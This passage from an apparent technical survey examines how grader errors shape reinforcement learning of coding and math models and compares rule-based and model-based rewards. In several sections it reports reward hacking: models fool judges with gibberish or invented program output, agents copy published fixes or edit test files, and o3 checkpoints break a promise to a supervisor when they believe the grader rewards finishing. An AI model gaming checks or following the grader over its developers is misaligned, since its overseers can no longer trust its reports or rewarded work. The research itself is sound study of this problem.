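The false positive in the second row raises a wrong patch's advantage from −0.58 to +1.29 and lowers the advantages of the two correct ones. The false negative in the third row lowers a correct patch's advantage from +1.73 to −0.38. In the last row, the wrong patch gets +2.65 because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to a rare pass. Without that error, all eight rollouts would have scored 0, so every advantage would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

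### Hard tasks and the share of wrong rewards

Let *p* be the share of rollouts that are really correct, *a* the share of wrong rollouts that the grader accepts, and *b* the share of correct rollouts that it rejects. Correct rollouts add (1 − *b*)*p* to the observed pass rate *q*, and wrong ones add *a*(1 − *p*):

$$q = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

The share of rewarded rollouts that are wrong is therefore *a*(1 − *p*)/*q*. For a grader with *a* = 5% and *b* = 10%, the results are:

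| Rollouts that are correct | Rollouts that pass | Passing rollouts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 22% | 18% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 73% |
| 0% | 5% | 100% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row, but on the hardest tasks most of the reward goes to wrong work. If developers use this grader to select tasks that the model occasionally solves, a task the model can't solve at all will appear to have a 5% success rate and get into the training set.

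With eight rollouts per group and a true success rate of 2%, about 33% of groups contain a wrong rollout that earned a reward, and only 14% contain a correct one that did. A perfect grader would give every rollout in most of these groups the same score, so the model would learn nothing from them.

If *a* stays the same, the problem shrinks as the agent improves and *p* rises. But an agent that learns to exploit the tests will also raise *a*.

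### When a grader stops being useful

The formula for the observed pass rate can also take the form

$$q = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

The quantity 1 − *a* − *b*, which statisticians call Youden's index or *J*, is the difference between a correct rollout's chance of passing and a wrong one's. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0.85 for the grader in the example. When *J* is 0, correct and wrong rollouts pass equally often, so the score contains no information about correctness. A test suite that accepts everything or rejects everything has a *J* of 0.

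*J* can also be negative, which means wrong work passes more often than correct work. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* mentions training tasks whose tests expect a typo from the original code. *J* would be negative for those tests if they rejected every correctly spelled result but passed an occasional one with the typo.

Rad and colleagues show that in a large group, the average advantage of correct rollouts exceeds that of wrong ones by

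$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For a task with a 20% success rate, this is 2.50 with a perfect grader and 2.05 with the example grader, or 18% less. At a 2% success rate, it falls by more than half, from 7.14 to 3.40. The same error rates therefore weaken the signal much more on hard tasks.

They then treat training as a continuous process and calculate how the success rate changes over time:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

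Every factor on the right-hand side except *J* is positive as long as the model solves the task some of the time. If *J* is above 0, the success rate keeps rising towards 100%, and grading errors affect only how long this takes. If *J* is 0, the success rate doesn't change, and if *J* is negative, it falls towards zero. False negatives make the approach to 100% especially slow. Without them, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is training time, but with them it shrinks only in proportion to 1/*t*.

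An experiment tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with rewards corrupted by different amounts. The model's accuracy on problems not used in training rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative.

This result is encouraging for developers, since a grader has to be very bad before its *J* reaches zero. But the theory assumes that every wrong solution is equally likely to pass, and with test suites some wrong solutions are more likely to pass than others.

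### Random errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random grading errors from systematic ones in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the solution is correct. A flaky test that occasionally fails at random comes close to this. A systematic error depends on the particular task or solution. For example, the seaborn test suite never tested missing values in x alone, so it will accept the same wrong patch every time an agent submits it.

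Training tolerates random errors fairly well. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with three tests each. Each time the model attempted a problem, the test results for the whole group had a fixed chance of all being reversed. They then measured the model's performance on 90 other problems using the correct test results.

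Without noise, the model scored 0.890. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that when the chance of a reversal was 20% or less, and lost about 2 points at 30%. At 40% and above, its score dropped substantially. These results are imprecise because each noise level had three to six training runs. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

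The tolerance makes sense because reversing a group's results also reverses its advantages. If 20% of groups are reversed, their updates on average cancel those from another 20%, leaving 60% of the original signal. This is also the value of *J* when *a* and *b* are both 20%.

Errors that change the order within a group seem to do more harm. At 10% noise, the final score was 0.883 when the researchers reversed whole groups, 0.863 when they reversed individual rollouts, and 0.852 when they reversed individual test results. Each of the last two figures is an average of only two runs.

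Part of the model's improvement also came from a penalty that stayed the same at every noise level. The model started at 0.487, partly because many of its early answers ran out of space before reaching the code. Any answer without a proper code block got this penalty, so the model could learn to finish its answers even if the test results were unreliable.

Plesner and colleagues point out that their artificial noise doesn't represent a grader with persistent blind spots. They also tried a real source of errors by replacing the tests with a small language model that predicted whether each test would pass. In the single run with this judge, the reward rose during training, but the trained model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652.

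### Errors that repeat

Egashira and colleagues built flaws into an otherwise perfect grader to see how systematic errors affect training. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When trained with the perfect grader, two small models improved from about 20% correct to 90%.

| Flaw in the grader | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting symbol | Delay |
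| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

The false negatives delayed learning but didn't prevent it, because the models could find ways around them. When the grader rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repetitive words that confused the language detector. False negatives that a model can't avoid do more harm. For instance, if a test rejects every correct patch for a task, the model can't learn from that task.

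When the grader accepted rough answers, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50. Most groups then had identical scores, so learning stalled. Loose numerical tolerances like those Rajan found in scientific graders could cause the same problem.

The two keywords affected accuracy differently because each came with a different way of answering. The model that learned to use "Certainly" put the word at the start and then did the arithmetic mostly as before. The one that learned to use "python" wrote a short program and made up the program's output. In one example, it gave −33.05 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. Since the grader accepted this, training did not push the model back to doing the calculation, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

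This collapse happened even though *J* couldn't fall below 0. The grader accepted every correct answer, so *b* was 0 and *J* was 1 − *a*. Rad and colleagues' result doesn't cover this case, because some wrong answers were certain to pass and others certain to fail.

To find out when a flaw is dangerous, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases in place of the keywords. They measured how often each phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases in worse answers caused collapse, while common phrases in better answers usually caused a plateau. Rare phrases in worse answers tended to disappear before the model could benefit from them.

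A low error rate at the start of training doesn't guarantee a good result. In another experiment, the researchers halved the range of rough answers the grader accepted, so it allowed errors in only one direction. This grader made fewer mistakes at first, but training with it went worse, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Using the perfect grader for one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the loss in the plateau cases, but the collapse case required it on every second step. The models generally kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

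These flaws were much easier to exploit than most gaps in a real test suite, which tend to differ from task to task. The same word worked on every problem, so a model that had used it once by chance could quickly learn to use it all the time.

### Weak and strong tests compared

Rajan showed that public training sets reward some wrong patches, but not whether this makes the trained models worse. Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems, with rewards based on either weak or strong tests. The weak tests were the original ones, about three per problem, and the strong tests were EvalPlus's additional ones, about 105 per problem. Zhang did five training runs of 400 steps with each set of tests and kept everything else the same.

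Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and the criterion for success before the results came in. The weak tests would count as not meaningfully worse if the data ruled out a loss of 1.5 points or more on problems the model hadn't trained on.

They met this standard. On 292 held-out problems, the version trained with strong tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the version trained with weak tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). But during training, the version with weak tests collected 8.4 points more reward. A developer who judged progress by reward would have greatly overestimated this model.

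The small difference is less reassuring because both versions improved by only about 2 points on the held-out problems. The data can't rule out a loss of 0.7 points, which would be about a third of that gain.

Over the five runs, 2,821 rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. Many of these programs weren't wrong, because the additional tests have faults too and sometimes use inputs that the problem doesn't allow. Zhang applied written rules to all the cases and classified 47.6% of the programs as truly wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. An earlier version of the rules had given 69%, and the figure fell as Zhang found more cases where the program wasn't at fault. Repeating the experiment with two other small models gave 45% and 63%, though the second figure comes from a less thorough check.

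An audit that took little compute predicted, before training, where the false positives would occur. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 solutions to each problem and calculated what share of the passing ones failed the additional tests. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded rollouts in training that were false positives. On problems where the audit had found a weakness, 45.9% of the rewarded rollouts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

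The model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. False positives were about as common at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. In the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs differed from one another. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded errors the model was already making, and that it didn't learn new ones from them.

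The damage was limited even though false positives sometimes received all of a group's positive reward. In 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed was a false positive, as in the last row of the first table. One possible reason for the limited damage is that the wrong programs had little in common. A mistake that earns a reward on one problem doesn't help on the next, whereas the word "python" earned a reward on every problem in Egashira and colleagues' experiment.

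### Why the result may not apply to stronger agents

Zhang limits the conclusions to models of this size, short tasks and short training runs. There are good reasons to expect grading errors to cause more trouble with a frontier agent.

A model can be rewarded only for the wrong solutions it produces, and stronger models can find gaps that weaker ones miss. In Rajan's audit, the stronger attacker got wrong patches past the same tests on more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may have been too weak to exploit most of the gaps in MBPP's tests.

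A coding agent also has more ways to cheat than a model that writes one short function. It can search the repository's history for the fix, as Poolside's agent did, or edit the files that control the tests. These methods work on many tasks, so they are more like Egashira's keywords than Zhang's scattered mistakes.

Longer training gives the model more chances to find a rare shortcut. If a shortcut produces the only pass in a group of eight, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, which makes the model more likely to use it again. Zhang ran two of the models for 800 steps and found no growth in false positives. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest increase for one of them, and both runs used the same 250 problems as before.

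Results from larger coding agents suggest that better tests improve training, but don't isolate the effect of false positives. The Qwen team used a judge to remove training tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match them. A model trained on the remaining tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The filter removes tasks whose tests reject correct work as well as tasks whose tests accept wrong work, so removing either kind could explain the gain. Rajan also cites Arctic-SWE, a project that strengthened the tests in three public training sets and reported better training results.

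The Qwen team also found that faulty tasks were much more common among tasks the model never solved. Developers may mistake these faulty tasks for hard ones and run many rollouts on them, although the model is unlikely to learn anything useful.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Rewarding a model for cheating on code might also make it behave badly elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in coding environments Anthropic uses for real training went on to show misconduct in unrelated evaluations (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025).

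Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the finding with openly available models and had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models on programming-contest problems in an environment with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes but told the model not to use them. In another, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, and the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that described them.

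All four models learned to cheat in most of the runs with the prompt. After training on the documents, only the two Olmo models did. Misconduct in other situations was much less consistent. With the documents alone, one run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model showed misconduct 65% of the time in a scenario about framing a colleague, and a second run did so 39% of the time. In the other evaluations reported for these two runs, the rates were 10% or lower. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, learned to cheat in runs with the prompt but showed little other misconduct.

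Cheating may not have caused all of the misconduct, either. In two models, training on the documents increased misconduct before reinforcement learning began. The small Olmo model also misbehaved slightly more when the researchers trained it in an environment without the loopholes. Golechha and colleagues therefore confirm that the effect can occur in other models, but not that reward hacking reliably causes it.

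It is also unclear whether ordinary grading errors could have this effect. The models in these experiments had information about the loopholes and chose to use them, and in the version with the prompt they did so against instructions. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment came from models making honest mistakes. Rewarding a function that mishandles missing values might not teach a model anything about cheating.

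### Learning to follow the grader

Training may also lead a model to care about what the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they explain how it differs from reward hacking. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader, while a reward-seeking model might behave well because it expects the grader to reward that.

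Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one style of Python code and company leaders who preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If each copy then writes in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model is following the grader rather than the company's leaders.

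On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. The average rose whether the documents set the grader against the company's leadership, its users or a fictional EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the models' preferences changed much less.

A second experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

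| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the documents for both columns, the company's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and much less honest when it believed the grader wanted results. The pattern was similar in a test where the model had to decide whether to falsify a report.

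Training a model to cheat had an even larger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. When Højmark and colleagues tested it on coding style, its behaviour shifted by an average of 86 percentage points towards whatever it believed the grader wanted, compared with 33 points for the original model. A weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original Kimi K2.5.

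The o3 results come from one training run of an older model, and safety training might have changed them. The researchers also tested the method on a model they had deliberately trained to please users. It correctly showed a preference for users in only one of four evaluations, and a slight preference for the grader in the other three. The researchers attribute those three results to the model's training, not to the method.

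Unlike the other effects in this section, reward-seeking doesn't require any grading errors. A model that correctly predicts what an accurate grader will reward, and acts on it, earns the same reward as a model that does what its developers intend, so training can't favour the intended behaviour. The two models behave differently only when the grader makes a mistake or the reward-seeking model predicts that its work won't be graded.

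## Rule-based and model-based rewards compared in agent training

A developer choosing a reward has to consider how a grader will handle the rollouts an agent produces after thousands of training steps, as well as those it produces today. *The Verification Horizon* proposes three criteria. *Scalability* is whether the grader is cheap enough to score every rollout in training. *Faithfulness* is how much of what the user wants the score reflects. *Robustness* is whether the verdicts stay accurate on unusual work and as the model gets better at exploiting weaknesses. In the Qwen team's view, most existing graders meet only two of the three:

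| | Scalability | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Good | Poor | Fairly good |
| Language-model judges | Good | Good | Poor |
| Expert review | Poor | Good | Good |

These general assessments have exceptions. For example, tests are fairly robust only if the developer has blocked shortcuts such as looking up the published fix.

Rule-based and model-based rewards differ in how finely they distinguish between rollouts. An all-or-nothing test has two possible results, while a trained scorer can give any value between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent solves a task 5% of the time and attempts it 16 times per training step. All 16 attempts will fail about 44% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those steps if the reward is pass or fail. A scorer could still give a higher score to a rollout that found the right file than to one that didn't. This only helps if the scores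 reflect real differences in quality.

### DeepSeek's case for rules

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues made an influential argument for rule-based rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set format so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, the reward came from test cases. The model also received an equally weighted format reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

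The developers said they did not use neural reward models on these tasks because they had observed models learning to exploit them during large-scale training. They also wanted to avoid retraining the reward model, which takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

DeepSeek's developers used reward models to make the final model, DeepSeek-R1, more helpful and less harmful. They trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, in which DeepSeek's earlier V3 model had chosen the better one. To reduce known biases, they had V3 judge each pair four times with the answers in random order, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length. Even so, in one training run the helpfulness reward rose while the model's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. The developers therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final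 stage's 1,700 steps.

This is good evidence against long training on a model of human preferences, but weaker evidence against a judge that compares work with a correct answer, since the helpfulness model had no such answer. DeepSeek had V3 judge some answers against references when it selected examples for supervised training. A judging mistake there can add a bad example, but because the dataset is fixed, the model in training can't adapt its answers to the judge.

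Rule-based rewards could also be slow to compute. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software-engineering tasks because they took so long to evaluate. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 7 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 41 points on AIME.

### Checking mathematical answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rule-based and model-based graders on mathematics. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four training sets and had GPT-4o label them, after confirming that its labels agreed closely with people's. When three popular rule-based graders checked answers from a strong open model, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest set. Rule-based graders can fail to match equivalent answers such as 3 hours and 180 minutes,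 or 0.5π and 90°. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems with more complicated answers.

Huang and colleagues then added a small language model to recheck the answers that the rules had rejected. Training took 25.7% longer, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for rules alone.

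Fine-tuning the small model on grading made it a more accurate judge but a worse source of reward. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and a smaller share of the answers it accepted were wrong. But after about 450 training steps with this judge, the reward surged while GPT-4o's grades for the model being trained fell. That model had learned that the judge would accept a single opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish, as a correct answer. Its best saved version averaged 55.6, and training later collapsed.

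Huang and colleagues tested a range of judges for such weaknesses by giving them 13 kinds of fake answer. Before fine-tuning, the small judge accepted 24% of answers that were just empty symbols, although the model trained with it had never exploited this. The researchers suspect that the model was too weak to find the flaw. A judge that is not exploited in one training run may therefore be exploited by a stronger agent. Larger judges were usually harder to fool, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0% of the fakes on average, compared with 1.2% for a general model of the same size.

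The most robust judge was xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning. It accepted about 1% or less of the fake answers of each main kind. When used as the reward, its grades stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. The researchers argue that written reasoning gives a fake answer more opportunity to mislead the judge, for instance by opening with a statement that the answer is correct. That is plausible, but xVerify also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of omitting the reasoning.

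Rule-based graders do worse on longer answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) studied problems whose answers are equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. Math-Verify, one of the three rule-based graders that Huang and colleagues had tested, failed to recognise that −4*n*i and −4i*n* are equal. Human annotators labelled answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and o3 was right in 94% of the 168 cases where two annotators gave the same label.

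That figure covers only disagreements, so it isn't o3's overall accuracy. The disagreements also show that rules can accept wrong answers, since the annotators labelled 93 of the 168 answers as wrong and Math-Verify must have accepted at least 83 of those. The researchers sampled both kinds of disagreement equally, so these numbers don't measure how common the error is. Still, the near-absence of false positives that Huang and colleagues found may not extend to complicated answers.

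Aggarwal and colleagues trained four models on problems of this kind with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, and reported improvements of 7 to 18% on their new benchmark. They found that a strong judge was crucial. In other experiments, smaller judges trained on the current outputs of the model they were grading worked better as rewards than gpt-oss-120b. Retraining the judge this way may help keep the model from exploiting it, but DeepSeek wanted to avoid this kind of retraining.

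### How SWE-RM learns to score patches

Grading a patch is harder than comparing an answer with a reference, because correct patches vary so much. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer that grades patches without running code. They collected more than 400,000 rollouts from agents built on Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4, working on tasks from public training sets such as SWE-smith and R2E-Gym. About 100,000 were usable. The fail-to-pass tests determined whether each rollout counted as a success.

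The scorer is a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads the full transcript and the patch, then answers yes or no to whether the agent resolved the issue. Its score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no":

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

where each *ℓ* is the log probability that the model assigns to that answer.

The scorer picked patches much better when it could read more text. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, only 12.5% of rollouts fit, and choosing the highest-scoring of 32 patches solved 67.4% of SWE-bench Verified. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, every rollout fit and the share solved rose to 74.4%. Training on twice as many successes as failures generally worked best. The researchers also removed tasks that no rollout had solved, since these often have unfair tests or vague descriptions.

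### Picking the best patch is not enough

Shum and colleagues found that a scorer can be good at picking the best of several patches, which is how developers usually evaluate scorers, and still fail as a training reward. Two early scorers, A and B, improved the result by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points when used to pick patches. Training improved steadily with A as the reward but collapsed with B.

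The difference arises because picking depends only on which patch gets the top score, while training uses all the scores. Suppose two scorers grade the same four rollouts, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score:

| Rollout | Good ranking: score | Minus average | Poor ranking: score | Minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +0.40 | 0.9 | +0.25 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.30 | 0.2 | −0.45 |
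| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.30 | 0.8 | +0.15 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.7 | +0.05 |

Both scorers give the highest score to the same correct patch. But training with the scorer that has the poor ranking also makes the other correct patch less likely and both wrong patches more likely.

Shum and colleagues also recommend measuring *AUC* and *expected calibration error*. AUC is the probability that a random successful rollout outscores a random failed one. It is 1 for the good ranking in the table and 0.5, no better than chance, for the poor one. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual success rates. For example, if 60% of the rollouts that score about 0.9 succeed, the gap for those rollouts is 0.3. In the conference version of *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 0.764 and a calibration error of 0.077 for scorer A, compared with 0.669 and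 0.210 for scorer B.

Because A was better at both ranking and calibration, the experiment can't separate their effects. Ranking probably matters more when the scorer is the only reward. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a scorer that is too confident by the same amount on every rollout produces the same updates as a calibrated one.

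### Tests alone, the scorer alone, and both

The finished SWE-RM combines with tests by simple addition:

$$\text{reward} = \text{score} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the tests pass,} \\ -0.5 & \text{if the rollout is unfinished,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Since the score is between 0 and 1, a patch that fails the tests can't get a higher reward than a patch that passes. The scorer mainly distinguishes between rollouts with the same test result.

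Shum and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen agent with different rewards. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 54.8% of tasks with the combined reward and 51.8% with tests alone. With the scorer alone, it improved faster at first but did less well later in training. The table gives percentage results on four other benchmarks, including those for a scorer trained on only 5,000 rollouts.

| Benchmark | Tests alone | SWE-RM alone | Both | Poorly calibrated scorer |
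|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 20.0 | 20.4 | 22.4 | 12.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.3 | 33.0 | 35.7 | 21.0 |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 18.5 | 18.8 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 30.0 | 31.3 | 32.5 | 15.0 |

The 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified comes from one rollout for each of 500 tasks, which is too few to establish a difference of that size. The combination also did best on the other four benchmarks, but the same trained agents produced all the scores, so a lucky training run could have raised them together. The poor scorer had a much clearer effect, lowering scores by 8 to 15 points compared with tests alone.

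The combination probably lets the agent learn from groups in which every rollout fails, but small differences in the scorer's output then have a large effect. If four failed rollouts score 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, dividing by the standard deviation gives the last one an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it were the only one of the four to pass under a pass-or-fail reward. The scorer therefore has to rank failures accurately, even though its training labels distinguish only success from failure.

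### DeepSWE and R2E-Gym

Agents can improve a lot with tests as the only reward. Jain's dissertation, *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (2026), describes training a coding agent called DeepSWE this way. (A later benchmark has the same name.) The agent solved 42.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each.

Ye and colleagues recently trained MiMo-V2.5 on their CodeMidas tasks with pass-or-fail test results and no reward model. Its score rose from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE. Other agents had reviewed the tests before training began, and their mistakes could leave bad tests in place. But they never graded the training rollouts, so the model couldn't learn to persuade them.

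R2E-Gym used two graders only after training, to choose among finished patches. One runs tests that a model has written to reproduce the bug, and the other reads the whole transcript without running anything. The agent solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. When the graders chose among 26 attempts, the solve rate was 43.7% with the test-based grader, 42.8% with the transcript grader and 51.0% with both, according to Jain.

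The combined gain of 16.6 points is almost the sum of the two separate gains (9.3 and 8.4), which suggests that the graders mostly make different mistakes. For instance, a scorer can rank patches that pass the same number of tests, which the tests alone can't do. DeepSWE also benefited from a hybrid, reaching 59% when choosing among 16 attempts. Neither result shows that the same hybrid would make a good training reward, because it was used only after training, when the agents could no longer adapt to it.

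### A judge that operates the page

Unit tests can't show whether a web page looks good. For this kind of work, the Qwen team used its interactive judge as a training reward. The judge scores a recording of planned actions in a browser.

In the experiment from *The Verification Horizon* described earlier, models gamed the static judges by writing longer code, but they didn't game the interactive judge this way. All the judges were language models, so the difference came from what they could observe. The interactive judge could see whether a menu opened, regardless of how long the code was.

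The interactive judge still reads the source code, so persuasive code can sway its grade somewhat. It also can't observe what a button does unless the plan includes pressing it.

The Qwen team also used this judge to select the best of four outputs as examples for further training. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 on a benchmark graded by people, independently of the judge. This result compares the model before and after the extra training, so it doesn't show how much better the interactive judge worked than a static one would have.

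### Combining two graders

Suppose two graders each accept 90% of correct work and 20% of wrong work, and their errors are independent. If both must accept, correct work passes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and wrong work passes 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If acceptance by either one is enough, work fails only when both reject it, so correct work passes 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the time and wrong work passes 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time. The last column assumes that 20% of the rollouts are correct.

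| Rule | Correct work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Passing rollouts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 90% | 20% | 47% |
| Both must accept | 81% | 4% | 16% |
| Either is enough | 99% | 36% | 59% |

Requiring both to accept works better here because the graders accept too much wrong work. Requiring only one can be better when graders mostly err by rejecting correct work. Huang and colleagues accepted a mathematical answer if either the rules or the judge did, which recovered correct answers that the rules had missed. However, an answer consisting of a lone opening brace also passed whenever the judge accepted it. Requiring both would have blocked the brace, but also the correct answers that only the judge accepted.

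It is rarely safe to assume that two graders make independent errors. Suppose 10% of wrong patches fool both graders for the same reason, and each grader independently accepts one in nine of the others. Each grader then accepts 20% of wrong patches, but 11% pass both, compared with 4% if the errors were fully independent. Training can make the problem worse by rewarding the patches that fool both. If patches with this shared flaw grow to half of all wrong patches, 51% of wrong patches will pass both graders.

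SWE-RM probably misses some of the same errors as the tests because they supplied its training labels. If a test suite never checks for missing values in one input, a patch that mishandles them counts as a success both in the labels and in the reward. The training data would also label a copied fix a success if the tests passed, even though the transcript can show that the agent looked up the answer. Shum and colleagues expect a large and varied dataset to compensate for noisy labels. That should work for random errors, but not for errors that many test suites share.

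The mathematics experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues have a similar weakness. The reference answer for each training problem was the majority vote of eight attempts by gpt-oss-120b, which was also the judge. An error that this model makes consistently could therefore become the reference answer and then be accepted by the judge. Graders that rely on different evidence, such as hidden tests and a monitor that looks for forbidden routes, are less likely to fail on the same cases.

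### When to use each kind of reward

Rule-based rewards are better than model-based ones when a program can accept nearly all correct work and reject nearly all wrong work, especially in a long training run. Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone in that case. For coding agents, this requires tests that cover the requested behaviour without requiring unstated details, and an environment where the agent can't copy an existing fix. If tests are too slow to run on every rollout, a model scorer may be useful for part of the training despite its extra errors.

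A model judge is the better choice when tests can't measure the important qualities, as with writing or visual design. The judge should be able to check claims against something outside the agent's control, such as a reference answer or the behaviour of a running page. Where this isn't possible, using the judge for only a few hundred training steps, as DeepSeek did, limits the time the model has to exploit it.

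Another option for open-ended work is to learn from users' reactions without turning them into a reward model. *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge that labeled 535,737 rounds of conversation between engineers and a coding assistant, based on how the users responded. Apart from the opening requests, 3.5% of the responses were positive and 20.0% were negative. The Qwen team trained on these labels directly because it expected a model to exploit the gaps in a reward model, and it reports gains on five internal benchmarks. This keeps the training signal close to what users want, but it requires many users, and they may approve of code whose faults they haven't noticed.

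The best way to combine rules and judges depends on how the rules fail. If tests accept too much wrong work, a judge should be able to veto a pass. If they reject too much correct work, a judge can overturn a failure, provided it is very hard to fool. If the tests are accurate but the rollouts in most groups all pass or all fail, adding a scorer's output to the test result gives the agent more to learn from. The developer should first check how well the scorer ranks rollouts with the same test result, since an AUC calculated over all rollouts mostly measures how well it separates passes from failures.

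## How graders are checked and repaired

A developer can find most of the faults described so far by running a grader on work whose quality is already known. The table lists five checks in the order a developer would run them, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

| Check | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The reference solution passes | Broken environments, changed dependencies, flaky tests |
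| The untouched environment fails | Tests that don't check the requested change |
| Different correct solutions pass | Tests that demand unstated details |
| Deliberately wrong solutions fail | Gaps in the tests, loose tolerances |
| Somebody reads the transcripts of surprising passes and failures | Copied fixes, unclear instructions, bugs in the grader |

Many benchmark pipelines automate the first two checks, which need only the reference solution and the starting environment. The first must be rerun after release because outside changes can break a task. Buchanan and colleagues report that every such change in Terminal-Bench 2.0 also broke the reference solution, so rerunning that solution detects these changes. Cheap models that only read the tasks often disagreed about which ones had changed. However, a wrong reference solution can pass tests built around it. When the same researchers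 audited 34 tasks from other benchmarks, human reviewers found an incorrect reference answer that the automated review had missed.

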